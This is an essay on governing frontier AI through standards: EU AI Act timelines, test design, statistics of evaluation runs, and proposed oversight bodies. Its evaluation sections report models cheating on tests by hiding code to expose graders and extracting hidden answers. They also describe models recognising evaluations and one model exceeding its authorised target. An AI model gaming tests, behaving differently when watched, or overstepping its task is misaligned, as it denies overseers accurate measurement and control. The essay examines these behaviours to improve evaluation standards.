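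Legislators postponed the duties instead. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the delayed standards as one of its reasons. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI used as a safety component in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

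Elected legislators had the authority to make this change, but a private committee's delay helped force it on them. A company that dislikes a rule can benefit from such a delay without winning a vote, though there is no evidence that any company on JTC 21 delayed the work on purpose. When a law cannot work without a private standard, the committee writing the standard has power over the law's timetable, even if no member wants that power.

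By late 2026 one standard had completed the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says that companies following it are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The Parliament's briefing listed the other standards as still in development. They include the one on risk management, where the drafters face the question of acceptable risk most directly.

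### The code of practice for general-purpose models

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It relies on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for it and which it has endorsed. The code took a different route from the standards:

| | Standards for high-risk systems | Code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts appointed through national standards bodies | Independent experts working for the Commission |
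| What the Commission does | Requests standards, monitors the work and assesses the result | Organises the drafting and assesses the result |
| What a company gains by following it | A legal presumption of compliance | A practical way to show compliance, but no presumption |
| Position in late 2026 | One in effect, the rest in development | In use |

The experts who drafted the code had no more of a mandate from voters than JTC 21's members do. But the Commission is much more closely involved in the code than in JTC 21's work, so people who object to the code know which public authority to blame. The code also avoids some of the delay of negotiating among national bodies. One weakness is that developers can decline to sign it, which gives the drafters a reason to keep it acceptable to the companies whose risks it is supposed to limit.

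The code doesn't set a common level of acceptable risk either. Under its safety chapter, each developer defines, justifies and applies its own criteria for accepting the most serious risks. The code is more specific about responsibilities inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

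In Europe, the developer of a frontier model currently makes the first judgement about acceptable risk, and the Commission's AI Office can question it. This is hard to defend as fair participation, because the people who bear the risk have no part in the developer's decision. If the Commission later requests standards for these models, a private committee could make some of that judgement instead, and its standards would carry the legal presumption of conformity that the code of practice lacks.

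## What a frontier AI evaluation standard would have to specify

A committee with every right to decide how much risk is acceptable would still have to turn its decision into a test. Take the rule put to the committee of 20, under which developers must hold back any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Two honest testers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite verdicts, because it leaves open which attacks are serious, what software the model may use and how many times it may try. A usable standard has to settle at least nine points:

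| Decision | What the cyberattack rule might say |
|---|---|
| Harm in view | Taking over a small company's network |
| Capability threshold | The model succeeds in at least half of its attempts |
| Model version and tools | The version planned for release, with the best agent software available |
| Effort to draw out ability | Up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt |
| Scoring rule | Looking up the answer online counts as a failure |
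| Number of runs | Enough to put the whole 95% interval on one side of the threshold |
| Safeguards tested | One set of runs with safeguards on and another with them off |
| Who sees the results | The regulator gets full logs and the public gets a summary |
| Retest trigger | A new version, better tools or six months, whichever comes first |

A standard would have to specify the harm first, because the harm determines which tests are relevant. Developers typically assess whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks or do AI research on its own, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A good result on one of these assessments is little evidence of how the model would do on the others.

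The threshold sets how much ability is too much, and so far each developer has largely chosen its own. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. The sceptics could be wrong about what the benchmarks mean, but with a shared threshold both companies would at least have judged their models by the same criterion.

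### Does cheating count?

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes skilled people. The test set has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

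| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be clearly below the threshold under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, and far above it if they counted as successes. If those attempts were discarded, it would be unclear whether the model was above or below the threshold.

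METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a sensible way to advise a developer, but it would be harder to defend under a binding rule, because a developer that disliked the conclusion could ask where the standard allowed testers to set the measurement aside.

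CAISI, the US government's testing unit, also found cheating in its own logs. NIST describes models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking exercises, and others that crashed a server with a generic attack when the task was to exploit a particular weakness. The crash is a failure if the test measures skill at finding weaknesses, but someone attacking a hospital may only want to crash its server. A standard therefore has to define cheating separately for each harm before the test begins, and it should require testers to report scores with and without the disputed attempts. It also has to set the instructions word for word, because METR believes the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

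### Tools and effort

A model works through a harness, the software that shows it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an unusually clean measurement of how much the harness matters. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions. It is not a safety test, but the designers of a safety test would also have to choose a harness.

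ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the higher score cost less ($18,817 against $26,098). Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness understated its models' abilities.

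People easily lose track of such conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. TNW admits making the same mistake.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with features its developer built for it. A safety standard mostly needs the second kind of result, since an attacker will use whatever works best. But the standard shouldn't let the developer choose the harness, because the developer would have a reason to pick a weak one when a high score would delay the model's release.

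A standard would also have to specify how many tokens a model may use on each task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. On longer simulated attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit. A standard could require testers to keep raising the limit until the score levels off, or to state that it hadn't.

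Testers who keep adjusting their prompts to the questions used for the final score may end up measuring how well the prompts fit those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), suggests a starting point: a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for adjusting prompts and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

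### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that developers used for years to show how well their models could program. An automatic grader runs tests on each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

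The most common flaw was a test that required details that were not in the problem description. One test accepted a solution only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name the model could not have learned from the description. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% fault rate applies to problems chosen because they looked difficult, so it overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. A committee that set a danger threshold of 90% would have been relying partly on faulty problems.

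OpenAI also found errors that inflated scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and all three models that OpenAI probed, from different companies, could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions, apparently because they had seen them in training. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but it was also criticising a version of the benchmark that it had built itself. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later found breaking issues in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

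When a test checks whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, a grader that rejects correct work is more dangerous than one that accepts incorrect work, because it makes a capable model look harmless. A standard should require independent experts to inspect the questions that models fail, and should specify who can suspend a test when the experts find a flaw.

### How many runs are enough?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that it estimates would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

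Ten attempts can't answer that. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the exact 95% interval runs between two values of p. At the lower one, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper one, three or fewer would:

P(3 or more successes) = 0.025 when p ≈ 0.07

P(3 or fewer successes) = 0.025 when p ≈ 0.65

The true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Nine successes in 30 attempts would give the same observed rate, but the interval would narrow to about 15% to 49%, with its upper end just below the threshold.

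More runs cost money, so some uncertainty will remain, and the standard also has to specify who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model succeeds less than half the time, 3 successes in 10 runs is not strong enough evidence, and the model stays off the market. If the regulator must show that the model succeeds at least half the time, the same result lets the developer release it. A 50% threshold alone doesn't settle who has the burden of proof, which may matter more than whether the threshold is 40% or 60%.

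Rare failures require far more runs. Suppose the standard says that an AI agent must go beyond its authorised task less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs would be 0.99ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence need that chance to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Evaluators need 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100, or 473 runs if they allow one failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 runs without a failure.

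OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. How reassuring the 0% is depends on the number of cases, since twenty clean runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%. A standard should therefore require developers to give the number of runs behind any percentage and to report every batch of runs they start. A model that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so a developer that could discard bad batches could repeat the test until it got a clean one.

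All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and representative of how people will use the model. Running one office scenario 299 times measures the failure rate in that scenario, but the rate may differ in other offices. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* addresses part of this problem by distinguishing a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. It uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a method that separates the uncertainty into its sources and estimates each question's difficulty. A standard could require this kind of analysis without prescribing a particular statistical model.

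### Safeguards, results and retests

A standard would have to specify whether the model's safeguards are on or off in each test, because the two conditions can lead to different verdicts. Tests with safeguards off measure what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its protections, while tests with them on measure what an ordinary customer could do. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with three companies in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards under these agreements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. METR also received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions alongside the final one.

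METR's report was subject to OpenAI's approval. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A standard could specify in advance which findings a developer may ask to keep confidential.

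The standard would also have to specify the minimum that developers must report publicly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on chemical and biological risk from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were among the most detailed then available. Each included useful details that the others left out. Outsiders need the same details from every developer to compare the models.

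Retests can't be tied only to product launches. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference from the earlier version is weak evidence by itself, because with so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, so AISI had good reason to conclude that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. New tools can have a similar effect, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

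A trigger such as "any significant change" would let the developer decide what is significant. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered whether the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world had changed in ways that mattered for risk, and judged it a low-risk incremental improvement. A standard could turn these questions into a checklist and have an outside assessor confirm the answers.

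### Secret tests under public rules

If a consensus body published its test questions for comment along with its drafts, developers' models would probably learn the answers, as happened with SWE-bench. A committee member who worked for a developer would also see the questions used to test her company's model.

The simplest solution is to publish what the test measures, how it works and what score counts as dangerous, while a separate team keeps the questions secret. NIST has begun to offer something similar with its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on data they have not seen (Defense One, 2026). It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet cover dangerous capabilities.

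In June 2026, US Executive Order 14409 created a classified set of cyber tests with a classified pass mark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, assess the models before the government makes the final decision.

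The SWE-bench audit strengthens this objection. People found flaws in the benchmark that an earlier review by expert engineers had missed, because they could read the questions and compare them with the models' answers. If a secret cyber test had similar mistakes, a dangerous model could pass it for years. There are good reasons to keep attack tasks secret, but they apply less to the threshold, since publishing "half of attempts on a 20-hour network attack" would not show anyone how to carry out the attack. The team that keeps the questions could also show them to independent reviewers with security clearance and publish each set after retiring it.

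Outsiders would still have to take much of the reviewers' work on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests four assurance levels to show how thorough a check was, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Such a label would stop a developer from presenting a brief check as a thorough one, though it couldn't prove that the reviewers were right.

### When a model recognises the test

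Some models behave differently when something in the text suggests that they are being evaluated. They may follow rules in a test of behaviour that they would break in ordinary use, or perform below their best in a test of ability. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning, which allowed METR to observe the model reasoning about its evaluation environment.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to report any text in which a model recognises that it is being tested, and to discuss how this may have affected the results. It adds that the absence of such text doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test, and that measuring unspoken recognition is still an open research problem. This undermines the calculation for rare failures, because if a model can tell tests from real use, 299 clean runs put an upper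 bound only on its failure rate in tests.

A standard that rewards developers only for a low failure count could make matters worse, because it gives them a reason to train away the visible signs of a problem. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to evade detection.

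Better tests can reduce this problem, but METR argues that an examination before release can't rule it out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A standard would therefore have to cover some of what developers do outside the test. It could require them to monitor how they use their models internally and share the incidents they find. It could also forbid them to train a model to make its written reasoning look good, which METR credits OpenAI with avoiding. Testers can't confirm that a developer meets either requirement by examining the model alone, so the standard would need auditors as well as evaluators.

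### Tests that wear out before the standard appears

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. Only six tasks in AISI's set of shorter tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. A test this easy for the best models is "saturated" and can't be used to tell which of them is more dangerous.

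Formal standards move much more slowly. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are writing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, for testing generative AI systems that work with text. They recorded the proposal in June 2025 and a year later still listed it as a newly registered project, although a working group had prepared a draft. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year, and the newest models were ahead of that trend. AISI doesn't offer the trend as a forecast, but if a committee wrote particular tasks into a standard, those tasks would probably no longer distinguish between models by the time it voted. A standard on how to conduct tests will go out of date more slowly than the tests themselves.

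### What the current drafts cover

Current work deals mostly with how to run a test and much less with what result is acceptable. In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University submitted their findings on how reliable AI agents are.

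The International Network built its July guidance on that draft. The guidance is practical, but it doesn't cover agents that use tools, attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret the results. These limits are reasonable for a first document, but they exclude most of what a committee would need for the cyberattack rule.

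In August, NIST invited comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that organisations can use to build assessments suited to their own goals. This flexibility helps a hospital test its own software, but it is less useful for comparing frontier developers, because each could build a different assessment.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the core cyber thresholds and how to test for them. This consensus came from people at the Forum's member companies, so it would not meet ANSI's balance requirement, but a balanced committee could use it as a first draft. In a separate report on outside assessors, the Forum admits that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare.

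ISO and the IEC have the widest participation. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended their AI committee's meeting in Singapore in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). They have finished one relevant document, a specification that applies existing software-testing standards to AI and sells for 159 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025). A document on verifying and validating AI systems has reached its final draft (2026). Another, on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), has been on ISO/IEC's list since April 2025. These documents are meant for all kinds of AI systems and set no limit on a frontier model's capabilities.

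### What should last and what staff should revise

A standard can stay useful in this field if the committee writes the parts that should last and leaves the rest to an annex that expert staff can revise in days or weeks. One way to divide the work is for the committee to decide any revision that changes how much danger the public has to accept, because acceptable risk is a value judgement. Staff can then make the revisions needed to keep measuring the same danger as models and tools change.

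| Subject | Lasting requirement | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and threshold | The kind of attack and the success rate that is too high | Simulated networks that currently represent it |
| Tools and effort | Use the best tools an attacker could plausibly get; say whether scores were still rising | Approved harnesses and token budgets |
| Scoring | Define cheating beforehand; report scores with and without it | Known tricks and how to detect them |
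| Runs | The level of confidence and who bears the remaining doubt | Number of runs for each test |
| Safeguards | Test with and without them | Current ways of getting round them |
| Results | What the regulator and the public must receive | Report templates and log formats |
| Retests | Any change likely to add dangerous ability, and a maximum interval | The checklist of changes |

Staff could still move the threshold unintentionally. Suppose they replace a saturated 20-hour attack with a harder one that takes people 40 hours, and keep the pass mark at 50%. A model the old test would have held back might now reach the market, although nobody voted to accept more risk. Staff can guard against this by running the same models on both tests and adjusting the pass mark until the verdicts match. If no pass mark does this, the two tests measure different things and the committee has to choose.

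If the standard is binding, the private nondelegation doctrine is a reason to have an agency approve each new annex as well. The agency could approve routine changes quickly if its own experts understood them.

Staff also need the power to withdraw a test on the day its answers leak. The lasting part of the standard has to specify what applies until a replacement is ready. Otherwise, a developer could get its model released because of a leak.

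## The frontier AI bodies proposed or enacted in 2026

A standard such as the cyberattack rule needs writers, testers, funding for both, and an authority that can overrule the writers and stop a model that fails. In 2026 companies, legislators and researchers proposed very different ways to divide this work. Thomas designed a single industry body under a federal agency. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, with no agency above it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would license private assessors. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would have the government test the riskiest systems itself. A voluntary accord with the White House leaves each company in charge of its own controls.

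| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who supervises | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's self-regulator | Its technical staff, with approval from its board and an agency | Its enforcement staff | Suppliers of computing power, through a levy | A federal agency | Extra tests or monitoring; the agency can suspend the model or fine the developer |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority | Undecided | Presumably its members | Nobody in government | Undecided |
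| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements; developers and assessors add the detail | Licensed private assessors | The developer | The Commerce Department | Recommended corrections; an emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |
| National AI Charter Act | The government | Government facilities | AI companies, through charter fees | A new federal authority | A high-risk system stays off the market |
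| White House accord | Each company | The company, then an auditor it chooses | The company | A committee of the company's own board | Possibly a case for breaking a public promise |

None of these is a contracted standard-setting body, though some come closer than others.

### One industry body under a federal agency

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay in July calling for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He told Axios that he wanted it working before the end of the year. Google had proposed a similar body, called a "FARO", in June. Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. All three proposals were based on FINRA, but Thomas points out that they left enforcement largely unspecified. In all three, a model should meet the body's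 standards before release, but they don't agree on who would check or what would happen if a developer disputed the result.

The best argument for such a body is that competition can discourage safety testing. A developer that spends three more months on safety tests releases its model later and may lose customers to a rival that didn't. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If a law made every frontier developer follow the same rules, none would fall behind by testing properly. A contract alone can't do this, because it wouldn't bind the rivals.

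For now, Thomas would apply the rules to any organisation with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The supervising agency, rather than the body, would update this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability, because the body's members could set the threshold to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Companies that run openly downloadable models in the United States would answer directly to the agency, which could keep a register of models that had passed tests at public expense. A company using one of them would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

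Thomas thinks the make-up of the board may matter more than any other choice. In April he wanted a seat for every member company. By July he preferred that the companies elect their governors, partly to stop any one firm from pushing through rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. Independent governors, who have no material business ties to a member, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has a similar balance, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

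If the AI board had the same numbers, industry's ten governors would need two independents to pass anything. But Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win a majority among both the industry and the independent governors, because he wants people whom the industry respects. Six of the ten industry governors could therefore reject every candidate they thought too strict. If three independent seats fell vacant in the meantime, industry would have a majority of ten to nine. The veto he would give the agency over candidates wouldn't fill those seats, so the statute would need another rule, such as keeping governors in office until their successors arrive.

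Technical staff would draft the rules, with help from engineers on loan from the companies. Separate enforcement staff would audit developers' work, from choosing training data to monitoring released models. Every model would have to pass safety tests, even if its developer planned to use it only internally. Thomas expects most disputes to end in a settlement. A developer that did not settle could appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

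He also expects companies to want their rivals inspected, since a strict rule usually burdens some more than others. That is plausible for many rules, but not for a lenient capability threshold that suits every company. His main safeguard is the agency, which could enforce the rules directly and punish the body for neglecting them.

Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the pay of a highly qualified AI engineer, so a staff of 100 would cost $100 million a year. He would fund the body through a levy on suppliers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. If they supplied $100 billion of computing a year, a levy of 0.1% would cover those salaries. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy to prevent the industry from underfunding the body and the body from growing unchecked. In April he had proposed funding it with fees from the AI companies. The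 levy gives any one developer less leverage over the budget than fees would, but it would have to cover the computing that a company like Google uses for its own models as well as the computing it sells.

Choosing a supervisor is harder, because the SEC knows how to oversee self-regulators but lacks the technical expertise and security-cleared facilities to test models for cyber or biological threats. Thomas would build the supervising agency around CAISI's testers, who would stay in the Commerce Department but move out of NIST.

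CAISI would have to be far larger. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At Thomas's rate, $10 million would pay for ten engineers. By November CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI to report to it informally. CAISI also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

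The usual objection to Thomas's design is that industry would capture the body. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with much more influence. Thomas replies that every regulator faces this problem and that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands. He accepts that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same high salaries, industry funding and quick procedures, but he doubts that it would, because it has repeatedly given this combination to self-regulators and never to a direct regulator. Congress might still do so if it were sufficiently alarmed.

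The body Thomas proposes would be private and would write rules for others, including foreign companies with no vote. It fails only the third condition for a contracted body, because its authority would come from a statute. His interim plan comes closer to meeting that condition. Developers would form a voluntary body, CAISI would approve its testing guidelines, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed them. The government would support the guidelines through its purchasing, but it still wouldn't have hired anyone to write them.

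### An industry body with no supervisor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google originally wanted federal oversight too. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

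According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to run enough tests.

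Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the plan set out no enforcement powers. The Authority could still be useful without them. If three leading developers reported incidents in the same format, outsiders could compare the incidents. A common qualification for auditors would help anyone who later had to license them. The companies could also start without waiting for Congress.

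But a company that disliked a result could presumably leave. The Authority would also decide which models need evaluating, and its founders compete with the companies it might leave out. According to 李, the first round of evaluations probably won't include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. These developers would then face rules their competitors wrote, much like the makers of plastic conduit in the electrical code case. It is unclear how a voluntary body would make them comply.

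Few people appear to be qualified for this work, judging by the names under discussion. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Either Barnes or Christiano could do the job well, but the Authority would need strict rules about which decisions they could take part in.

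The Authority would be a private body that writes standards, but it would have no government contract, and no agency could change its standards. It is therefore less like a contracted body than Thomas's design is. As planned, it would be closer to an ordinary industry consortium.

### Licensed assessors: the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups and gives the largest the most duties:

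| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
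| Very large frontier | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. The licensed assessor judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. The assessment matters more because a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

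A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. Each applicant for an assessor's licence would submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods, and show how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding its whole plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes having competing assessors who can improve their methods while the government holds them to a single public standard.

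That standard gives the assessor a lot of discretion. The bill requires enough protection to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is close to the cost-benefit test from the discussion of legitimacy, p < B/H. An assessor that values a model's benefits at $10 billion and the harm from a catastrophe at $1 trillion could accept a probability of catastrophe of almost 1%. An assessor with the same estimate of harm that values the benefits at $1 billion could accept only a tenth of that. Unless the Under Secretary prescribes a way to value benefits, the public's exposure to risk could depend on which assessor the developer hires.

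The assessor must send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will address any problems, and the assessor has another seven to judge whether that is adequate. A negative judgement doesn't automatically take the model off the market. The bill provides for fines of up to $1 million a day for violations such as denying the assessor access, and it lets the Under Secretary specify when corrective action is mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce can also suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and an assessor that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. It is uncertain what would happen to a model that has poor safeguards but poses no imminent catastrophic risk.

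Two of the bill's defaults favour developers. The duty to hire an assessor begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has capacity for a client, so it never begins if nobody qualifies. The Under Secretary can also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model.

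### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have promoted a broader version of this approach, called "regulatory markets". Thomas describes a system in which a government expert group sets the outcomes that developers must achieve and licenses private auditors to check them. Developers may not deploy a model without an auditor's approval, so auditors have more power than the FRONTIER Act would give them. The attraction is that auditors would compete to find cheaper and better ways to check the same outcomes.

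Thomas objects that the expert group could not know whether the auditors' results were valid without developing and running its own tests, so the government would pay for much of the work twice. The group could limit this cost by rechecking only a random sample of reports. If five developers each received two reports a year and the group fully rechecked each report with 10% probability, it would redo one assessment a year on average. An auditor that wrote all ten reports would have about a 65% chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Spot checks could therefore catch an auditor that was always lenient, but they would miss most one-off mistakes.

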